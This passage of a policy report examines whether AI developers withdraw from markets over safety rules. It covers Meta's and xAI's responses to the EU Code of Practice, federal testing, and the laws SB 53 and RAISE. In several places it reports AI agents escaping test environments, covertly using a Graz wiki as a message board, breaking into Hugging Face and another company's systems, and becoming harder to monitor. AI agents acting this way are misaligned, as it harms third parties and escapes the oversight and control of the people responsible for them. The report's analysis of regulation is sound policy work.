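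X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, threatened its representative with arrest, but it kept the service running. Moraes then had the service blocked because X no longer had a legal representative, which Brazil requires of companies operating there. X appointed one, complied with his orders to block accounts and paid about $5 million in fines, and Brazilians regained access on 8 October. Like OpenAI in Italy, X met the government's terms to regain a large audience.

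### Why the companies withdrew

How much a company earned from a service best explains these outcomes. The longest withdrawals were of products that earned little or no money directly, while X and OpenAI restored their main products within weeks. Canada is the closest to a controlled comparison, because its Online News Act applied to two companies at once. Meta blocked news on 1 August 2023. Google had also threatened to remove news links, but a search engine is much less useful without news, and in November Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

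Low earnings can't be the whole explanation, since companies keep many unprofitable services going in many countries. The service must also be costly or risky to provide. In Spain and Canada, Google faced a mandatory payment, but the lack of any upper limit seems to have troubled it more than the payment itself. It accepted the Canadian law once the government settled for a fixed annual sum. For political advertising, the problem was liability. Fines could reach 6% of a company's annual turnover, and the definition of a political ad was broad enough to cover campaigns on social issues in 27 countries. Meta had similar doubts about Llama because nobody could tell it whether training on European data was lawful, and breaches of EU data protection law can cost 4% of worldwide turnover. China is an exception, because filtering results was cheap and Google knew how to do it. Google probably withdrew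 out of concern for its reputation and because of its managers' convictions.

Fear of setting a precedent is harder to test as an explanation, though it fits Meta's behaviour over news well. In February 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, blocked news in Australia for about a week and got the government to amend a law that would have made it pay publishers. Canada modelled its own law on Australia's, and legislators in the United States were considering similar bills. The Canadian government had estimated that Meta would pay about C$62 million a year, which the company could easily have afforded. But Meta also claimed that news was worth very little to it, so it might have refused to pay even without the risk of setting a precedent. Other companies gave in despite the precedent. X obeyed Brazil even though other governments could see that pressure had worked, and OpenAI extended the changes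 it made for Italy to the rest of Europe.

These cases were chosen because a company withdrew, so they can't show how often a payment or an uncertain liability leads to withdrawal. They do suggest which safety demands are most likely to cause it. A frontier developer's main model resembles X in Brazil more than Google News in Spain, and the company can estimate the cost of submitting it to a defined test. A rule that made developers liable for whatever other people did with a freely downloadable model would be much more like the cases of long withdrawal, because the liability would have no clear limit and the downloads earn nothing directly. Meta objected to SB 1047 over this kind of liability.

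### Privacy, competition and catastrophic risk

The 13 AI cases are ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek, Llama and the ten late launches. Data protection was the main issue in five: ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Bard and Meta AI. Competition law was the issue in Apple's two. No company or regulator publicly tied the other six to a particular rule. The stated reason was never copyright or safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

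The zero for catastrophic risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the cases began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on the most powerful models took effect. Companies could not have withdrawn over duties that did not yet apply, though they might have held back in anticipation. Worries about safety rules could also be behind the six unexplained cases. But several of those delays affected Britain or Switzerland, which do not apply the AI Act but have data protection laws that closely resemble the EU's. OpenAI initially kept advanced voice mode, Sora and Dots from individual subscribers in both countries as well as the EU, and Muse came to Britain only a month before it came to the EU.

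## Meta's and xAI's refusals

No company has publicly blamed rules on catastrophic risk for keeping an AI product out of Europe. But in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to follow such rules, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. Most of their rivals joined the code, and Meta and xAI both kept doing business in Europe.

Companies can sign the Code's chapters separately, and the chapters differ in strictness, so the Code is a useful test of the withdrawal claim. If strict safety demands drive developers away, a developer choosing among the chapters should decline to sign the one with the strictest safety demands. xAI signed that chapter but not the other two.

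### The three chapters

Independent experts drafted the Code. Its transparency chapter gives every provider of a general-purpose model a standard form for details such as the model's size, how the company trained it and where the training data came from. The provider keeps the form up to date and shows it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the same information.

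The copyright chapter turns the AI Act's requirement for a copyright policy into specific commitments. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls or use known piracy sites when they collect text from the web. They also agree to respect machine-readable notices that publishers use to keep their pages out of training data, take steps against output that copies protected works, and handle complaints from rights holders.

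The safety and security chapter contains 32 of the Code's 40 measures and, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge its models' risks and when it will act on them, and gives the AI Office the full text. For each new model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

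The company decides how much of each risk it will accept, then tests whether the model stays within those limits. If it doesn't, the company must add safeguards until it does, or withhold or withdraw the model. The company gives the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead by the time of release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

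After release, the company must report a serious incident within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if there is a major security breach such as the theft of the model's weights, and ten days if someone dies.

Much of the safety chapter resembles a responsible scaling policy, since the company still sets its own limits. But an authority reads the company's reasoning and outsiders run some of the tests, so the chapter reaches the third level of the strictness scale. The transparency chapter reaches only the second, because it requires the company to hand over information but not to let anyone examine the model. The copyright chapter is not a safety demand.

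### Who signed and what the others objected to

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. It lists xAI separately as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. Meta is not on the list, but neither are Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

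Meta announced its decision on 18 July 2025 in a statement by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet) quotes Kaplan as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with European companies that had asked for more time. He argued that the overreach would slow the development and use of frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on it.

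The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. For example, both require providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but only the Code requires outside evaluators. The Code is voluntary, however, which weakens the objection. A provider that thinks a measure exceeds the law can decline to sign the Code and show that it complies with the law in another way, as Meta chose to do.

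Google raised similar complaints and signed anyway. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage developers from building and releasing models in Europe. It thought the final text was better than the first version, on which it had submitted comments, and it promised to keep pressing for a lighter approach, a response Hirschman calls voice.

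On 31 July, the day before the Commission published its first list of signatories, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice* quotes xAI as calling the rest of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI and Google therefore disliked some of the same provisions, and neither publicly objected to testing models for severe risks.

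xAI's choice is good evidence that a developer can refuse a demand for reasons unrelated to how strict it is on safety. The chapter xAI accepted asks for more on safety than either chapter it refused. But the company's owner, Elon Musk, has worried publicly about dangerous AI for years and had already supported SB 1047, so xAI may be unusually willing to accept such demands. Signing was also only a promise. Three weeks earlier xAI had released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its safety tests, and researchers at rival companies criticised it for that.

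Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* points out that the Commission had already told companies they could opt out of particular chapters. If Meta had objected only to the copyright or transparency provisions, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. Meta turned down the safety chapter too, either because it disliked its contents or because it did not want to endorse any part of the Code. Kaplan's general wording fits either explanation, so strict safety demands may have contributed to Meta's decision even though they can't explain xAI's.

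### What refusal cost

Both companies must still comply with the AI Act despite refusing the Code. A provider may show compliance by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI must do it for transparency and copyright.

The Commission mainly offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. A company that hasn't signed must explain its own methods, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare them with the Code's and explain any gaps. Meta may therefore have to address the Code's measures in detail without having accepted them. Kroet reported that non-signatories could also expect more inspections.

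The European Commission set no deadline for signing the Code, so Meta can still join and xAI can still add the other chapters. The Commission published the Code less than a month before the duties took effect, and a cautious company might have wanted to see how officials applied it before signing. That would explain a delay of several months better than one of more than a year.

Officials could do little to a reluctant provider before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the first of these is a power to demand documents and information from any provider, whether or not it has signed. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and formal powers as an option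 when talks are not enough. The office was already holding such talks before August and expected to hold more.

The AI Office does not name the companies it talks to, and it appears not to have announced any formal step against Meta or xAI under the Act. This could mean that the two companies comply by their own methods, that private talks are going well, or that the office has not yet dealt with them. Nobody outside can tell which, so the consequences of refusing remain unknown. If they turn out to be minimal, the companies that signed will have less reason to keep to the Code.

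The Commission did act against Musk's companies under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X, the social network that xAI owns. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that manipulated sexual images, possibly including images of children, had appeared on X and that the case concerned its Grok tool. The episode shows that signing the safety chapter is a poor guide to a company's conduct in general, because the chapter concentrates on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, while xAI got into trouble over a much more common harm.

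### Meta and federal testing

In the United States, the two companies' positions were reversed. xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft accepted testing by CAISI in May 2026, which left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement.

The Trump administration sent Meta confidential emails pressing it to join the agreement, the New York Times revealed on 23 June. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) reported Meta's reply that it was still settling the details, hoped to sign soon, and shared the administration's aim of leading the world in secure frontier AI. Meta did not say which details were unresolved. It had already released Muse Spark, its newest model, in April.

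Meta would lose no customers by declining CAISI's tests, so the main pressure on it came from publicity and its relations with officials. That pressure grew in June, when an unflattering story appeared and an administration Meta had courted made its request.

Six weeks later Meta accepted a similar arrangement. At the White House meeting of 4 August, it and other companies agreed to the unpublished voluntary framework for government review. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Meta among the participants. Nolan reports that officials asked for models close to launch rather than early versions, and that several parts of the administration would share the reviewing. In September Meta also signed the White House accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped to shape, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

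It is less clear whether Meta ever signed the CAISI agreement itself. CAISI announced its agreements with the other five companies, but neither it nor Meta seems to have announced one between them. Meta may have signed quietly, or the August framework may have made a separate agreement seem unnecessary. Either way, Meta, the last holdout, moved towards outside testing after the government pressed it harder. Britain's ministers are relying on the withdrawal claim, which predicts that pressure would push a reluctant company further away. Meta's case runs against that prediction, though one case can't establish how companies generally respond.

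### xAI's lawsuits

xAI has also fought two state laws in court, and neither is about catastrophic risk.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the company bought or licensed them. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it took xAI's trade secrets without compensation, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown in enough detail which secrets the summary would expose.

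In April xAI sued over a Colorado law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The law would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI claimed that this would force it to make Grok reflect the state's opinions. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. In May, before the law took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower one that starts in 2027.

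xAI got much more from Colorado than from California, but the lawsuit was probably not the only reason. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, and businesses had complained about it since 2024. Federal support also made xAI's threat more serious than a company's complaint alone would have been.

xAI sued in both states and kept offering Grok there. Suing let it contest each rule without giving up any customers, so for any company that can afford lawyers, a lawsuit costs less than leaving. Neither suit challenged SB 53, the California law that requires xAI to publish a plan for severe risks and report critical incidents.

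### Why they held out

The table sets out how the two companies responded to the main arrangements. The levels are those of the strictness scale.

| Arrangement | Level | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 1 | Joined | Joined |
| Code of Practice, transparency chapter | 2 | Declined | Declined |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter | Not a safety demand | Declined | Declined |
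| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | 3 | Declined | Signed |
| CAISI testing agreement | 3 | None by late June 2026 | Agreed in May 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 3 | Signed | SpaceX, its owner, signed |

Both companies accepted some third-level demands but refused at least one milder demand. The strictness of a safety demand is therefore a poor predictor of whether they accept it, and other explanations are worth examining.

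Legal exposure explains xAI's choices well. The Code's transparency chapter, its copyright chapter and the California law all concern what a company discloses or promises about its training data. Such information can help rivals copy a company's methods and help rights holders sue. xAI accepted a chapter that required it to reveal a great deal about dangerous capabilities, but in both Europe and California it resisted revealing where its data came from.

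Meta had similar worries in July 2025. Three weeks before Kaplan's statement, a federal judge had ruled largely in Meta's favour in a case brought by authors over its use of pirated copies of their books to train its Llama models. The judge stressed that the authors had argued their case badly and that other companies might lose. Meta therefore had good reason to avoid a public promise about piracy sites. But Anthropic signed the whole Code while facing a trial over pirated books, and OpenAI signed while newspapers and authors were suing it. Legal risk was common to the whole industry, so it can't by itself explain why only Meta refused to sign any of it.

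Open weights once set Meta apart more clearly. Meta let people download Llama, while most of its rivals ran their best models on their own computers. A company can't monitor or recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and users can train the safeguards out of it, so several of the safety chapter's measures would have been much harder for Meta than for OpenAI. Advance testing would also be less reassuring, because the testers would have to consider everything people might do to the model later.

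This explanation was good in 2025 but is much weaker now. Muse Spark, unlike Llama, is proprietary (Quartz, 2026), so Meta had a closed model on the market while it was still negotiating with CAISI, and it could have signed the EU's safety chapter at any time after April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported in October that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its Muse Wonder model, a choice that would affect how it files in Europe. Publishing them would probably spare Meta little paperwork, because the Act excuses open-source models from some of it only if they pose no systemic risk. A model that matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Meta claims Muse Wonder does, almost certainly poses such a risk.

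Releasing open-weight models may still bring advantages in Washington. Nolan's sources said that the August framework appeared to leave out such models, and that facing fewer obstacles could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A company in Meta's position might want to keep the option of releasing them.

**Political alignment** with the Trump administration could explain Meta's refusal to sign the Code. Bertuzzi reported that the administration was attacking EU technology rules, including the Code, in 2025. Meta was already in dispute with Brussels over competition and privacy, and its refusal would please the White House. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, even though Google had been fighting the Commission over much larger fines.

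Meta was also the last to join a voluntary programme run by the Trump administration, although alignment predicts that it would join quickly. Zuckerberg's influence suggests that Meta prefers rules it can help to write. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) describes an August phone call between Zuckerberg and Trump, relaying a Business Insider report based on a White House official. Zuckerberg objected to a proposed national AI regulator but did not ask Trump to drop it. He wanted its members to share the president's preference for light regulation. A month later Meta signed an accord under which each company hires its own auditor.

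**The cost of the safety measures** is the explanation closest to the withdrawal claim, but it has little support for either company. xAI volunteered for the most expensive chapter, and Meta already does much of the work. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. Meta added several layers of safeguards, judged that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. It also let outsiders take part in its tests. Irregular, a security company, was running a hacking evaluation of the model when a misconfigured setup gave it access to the internet, where it broke into another company's systems.

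Since Meta pays for such tests anyway, signing the safety chapter would mainly have added the reports to the AI Office and the obligation to give reasons. CAISI's tests would have taken some engineers' time and perhaps caused a delay. But Meta would have given up control over who examines the model and who hears about the results. A company might care about that control because, as Meta's own report shows, the decision to release Muse Spark 1.1 depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and only Meta had to be satisfied that they were.

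Companies can value that kind of control highly even when the tests cost little, so officials shouldn't conclude that developers will accept any inexpensive demand. But the wish for control depends on who does the testing and what they may do with the findings, and doesn't grow steadily as tests get stricter. Governments can negotiate over those terms without asking for less testing.

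## Laws that developers opposed and now operate under

Meta and xAI could turn down the EU's Code of Practice because it was voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, as are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Industry lobbied against all three laws, lawmakers weakened each in some respect before it took effect, and no frontier developer has left a market because of them. Developers may have stayed because they tolerate binding laws, or because lawmakers had already removed the provisions they would not accept. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what lawmakers removed and how developers behaved afterwards.

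### How the EU's rules for general-purpose models took shape

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems or screen job applicants has no single purpose. In December 2022, the member states proposed closing this gap by extending the high-risk requirements to these models, but their version would have exempted any provider that, in good faith, excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions.

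OpenAI had started lobbying on this point months earlier, according to documents that Time magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests and published in June 2023. The arguments Time reported were about definitions. At a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI told officials it was worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, eight months before Altman talked publicly about leaving Europe, it sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, because it thought a separate duty to label such output would be enough. The company later said it had commented at the request of policymakers.

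In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted separate rules for foundation models. As OpenAI wanted, the rules did not classify these models as high-risk, but they would have placed demanding requirements on every provider, however small its model. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in doing so. They would also have had to reduce energy use, register their models in an EU database and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

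Researchers at Stanford University compared ten providers' practices with twelve of the draft's requirements that month, and none met them all. BLOOM, an open model, scored highest, with 36 out of 48. GPT-4 scored 25 and Anthropic's Claude scored 7. The researchers still thought compliance was feasible, because much of the shortfall was in disclosure, which a company can fix without retraining its model.

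At the end of June, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against Parliament's version. They warned that innovative companies would move their activities abroad and investors would withdraw from European AI. Most of the signatories' companies used or invested in AI but did not train frontier models.

Negotiators settled the final rules in December 2023, a month after France, Germany and Italy had pushed for codes of conduct. They divided the duties into two tiers, the heavier one for models with systemic risk. All providers must have a copyright policy, keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers in the heavier tier must also report serious incidents. The negotiators dropped the EU database for these models, the duty to use independent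 experts and a general duty for every provider to reduce risks.

The final Act gave developers lighter duties than Parliament's version but made enforcement stricter. Parliament's version would have allowed fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million for providers that broke the foundation model rules, and left most enforcement to national authorities. The final Act raised the maximum to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, and made the Commission the sole enforcer, with the power to order a model off the market.

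### The calls for delay in 2025

In mid-2025, companies and some governments tried to postpone the Act. In June, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked EU leaders for a pause, and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, supported one. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

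Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. But the EU later postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring got their delay, but those that train the largest models did not.

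This is a rare case of the industry asking for a specific concession on frontier models and being refused. Within a month, Mistral, which had signed the letter, and several of the trade association's members had agreed to sign the Code. The refusal had little effect on them at first because the Commission couldn't enforce the duties for another year. Frontier developers therefore already had a delay in enforcement, though not in the duties themselves.

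### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

Two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI publicly set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The Commission was less well prepared. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

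The Commission first used its powers in late August, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. According to Cornelißen, some questions covered safety and security, especially of the most advanced models, and others covered copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not in informal contact with the office. A company that keeps talking to the office may therefore avoid a formal request, which carries a risk of fines for a misleading answer. The legal power gives companies a reason to cooperate informally, much as Segerson and Miceli's model of pollution agreements would predict.

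OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies in regular contact. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the companies gave ENISA access voluntarily, they were expanding their cooperation a month after the Commission gained the power to fine them.

OpenAI's handling of an incident was less reassuring. On 5 September it confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. Regnier said reports were not just a formality and had to state precisely what the company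 would do.

He also told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that a formal dialogue usually comes before such an order. The company can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. A provider can therefore bargain before it faces the most severe penalty, and would have little reason to leave before the dialogue ended.

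In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from test environments. It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies replied.

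*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

An investigation would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, it doesn't cover the conduct that has alarmed officials most, and developers have less reason to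 fear it than the size of the fines suggests.

Some campaigners doubt that the Commission can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, other organisations and researchers such as Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A company that expects no checks can comply on paper with little effort.

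### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise him on how to regulate frontier AI. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* explains that the group's report became the basis for SB 53, a bill by Scott Wiener, the senator who also wrote SB 1047. The report recommended grounding policy in evidence and making AI systems more transparent, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site.

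Wiener's new bill began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, both taken from SB 1047. That summer he added duties for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. He left out several of the older bill's demands:

- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm
- the duty to be able to shut a model down completely
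- the duty of large computing providers to check the identity of customers who could be training a dangerous model
- fines linked to the cost of training, which could reach 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones

SB 1047 would have required outside audits starting in 2026. Versions of SB 53 from the summer would have required them annually, but only from 2030, and legislators removed that weaker requirement in September, shortly before the final votes.

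Trade groups still opposed the bill. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee listed TechNet, which represents large technology companies, among the groups opposed unless the bill was amended, but cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised state laws of this kind more generally. In Lehane's August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed the EU's Code. The company did not ask Newsom to reject the bill outright.

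Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes it as California's second attempt at comprehensive regulation of the largest AI companies. Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules. The law gave OpenAI part of what its letter had asked for by letting the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident reports.

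Large frontier developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

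The highest EU fine for the hypothetical company described earlier was €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. A single SB 53 fine would hardly affect a company that size. The law has more influence through the information it makes public and the damage to a company's reputation if a court finds that the company broke its own framework.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

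The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers published the frameworks it required. Within six weeks, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was confident it complied.

In September the group accused OpenAI a second time. It said the company had promised to publish risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its newest releases (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

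Both complaints depend on OpenAI's own promises, because SB 53 lets a developer decide much of what its framework contains and then requires the developer to follow it. This gives a developer a reason to promise less. It could replace a promise to publish an assessment with a vaguer promise to consider one, although it would have to publish and explain the change. It would then be cooperating less without leaving California or breaking the law.

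### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's suit of November 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, relies on much older and broader laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code allows public bodies to act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights shared by a community. SB 53 isn't cited there, but it could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws.

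SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this choice. A developer has to report losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the other categories mostly concern catastrophic risk. The incident in which agents broke into a website and read some customer datasets may not have met the definition. Because a law written for frontier AI was a poor fit for the most prominent frontier AI accident so far, the state turned to laws it also uses against ordinary businesses.

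The complaint alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as tightly controlled. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the incident "was entirely foreseeable".

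The allegations about the state's investigation bear more directly on cooperation. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The complaint claims that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of obstructing state investigations.

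These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI denies being secretive and, as Boone noted, told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. If the claims are true, OpenAI complied only formally and shared as little as it could. It still told the state about more than 80 incidents, far more than the public knew about, so even grudging compliance with a legal demand produced information that voluntary disclosure had not.

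The penalties depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The orders the state wants could matter more to OpenAI than the fines, because a judge could decide how the company must run its tests.

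OpenAI can't escape California's suit by moving its head office out of the state, because the state is suing over things that have already happened.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025. An early version required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections before passing the bill in June. They kept a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

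Trade groups warned that companies would withhold their models from New York. Shortly after the vote, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was concerned that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsors replied that it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, and in December she proposed replacing most of its text with language based on SB 53. The sponsors accepted many of her changes in exchange for keeping some stricter terms. The agreement removed the ban on risky releases and reduced the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law now applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do.

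New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days in most cases. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining large, reluctant companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended law, while asking Congress for a national one. Supporting it committed them to little extra work, because a developer that already complies with SB 53 has most of the necessary documents. Until the duties begin in January 2027, nobody will know how companies respond to the new office or whether they meet the 72-hour deadline.

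### The campaign for a federal override

A company that dislikes a state law can also ask Congress to override it. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies could work voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from the many AI bills states were considering. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a warning in the same submission about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI was offering voluntary cooperation as a substitute for binding law, which makes sense for a company only if voluntary cooperation is less burdensome.

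The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation on 22 May 2025, as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive argued publicly that ten years was far too long. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

Supporters tried again that autumn by proposing to attach an override to the annual defence bill, but they failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The White House asked Congress for an override in March 2026, and the draft bill that Pillsbury described in June would have suspended some state laws only temporarily. SB 53 has remained in force throughout.

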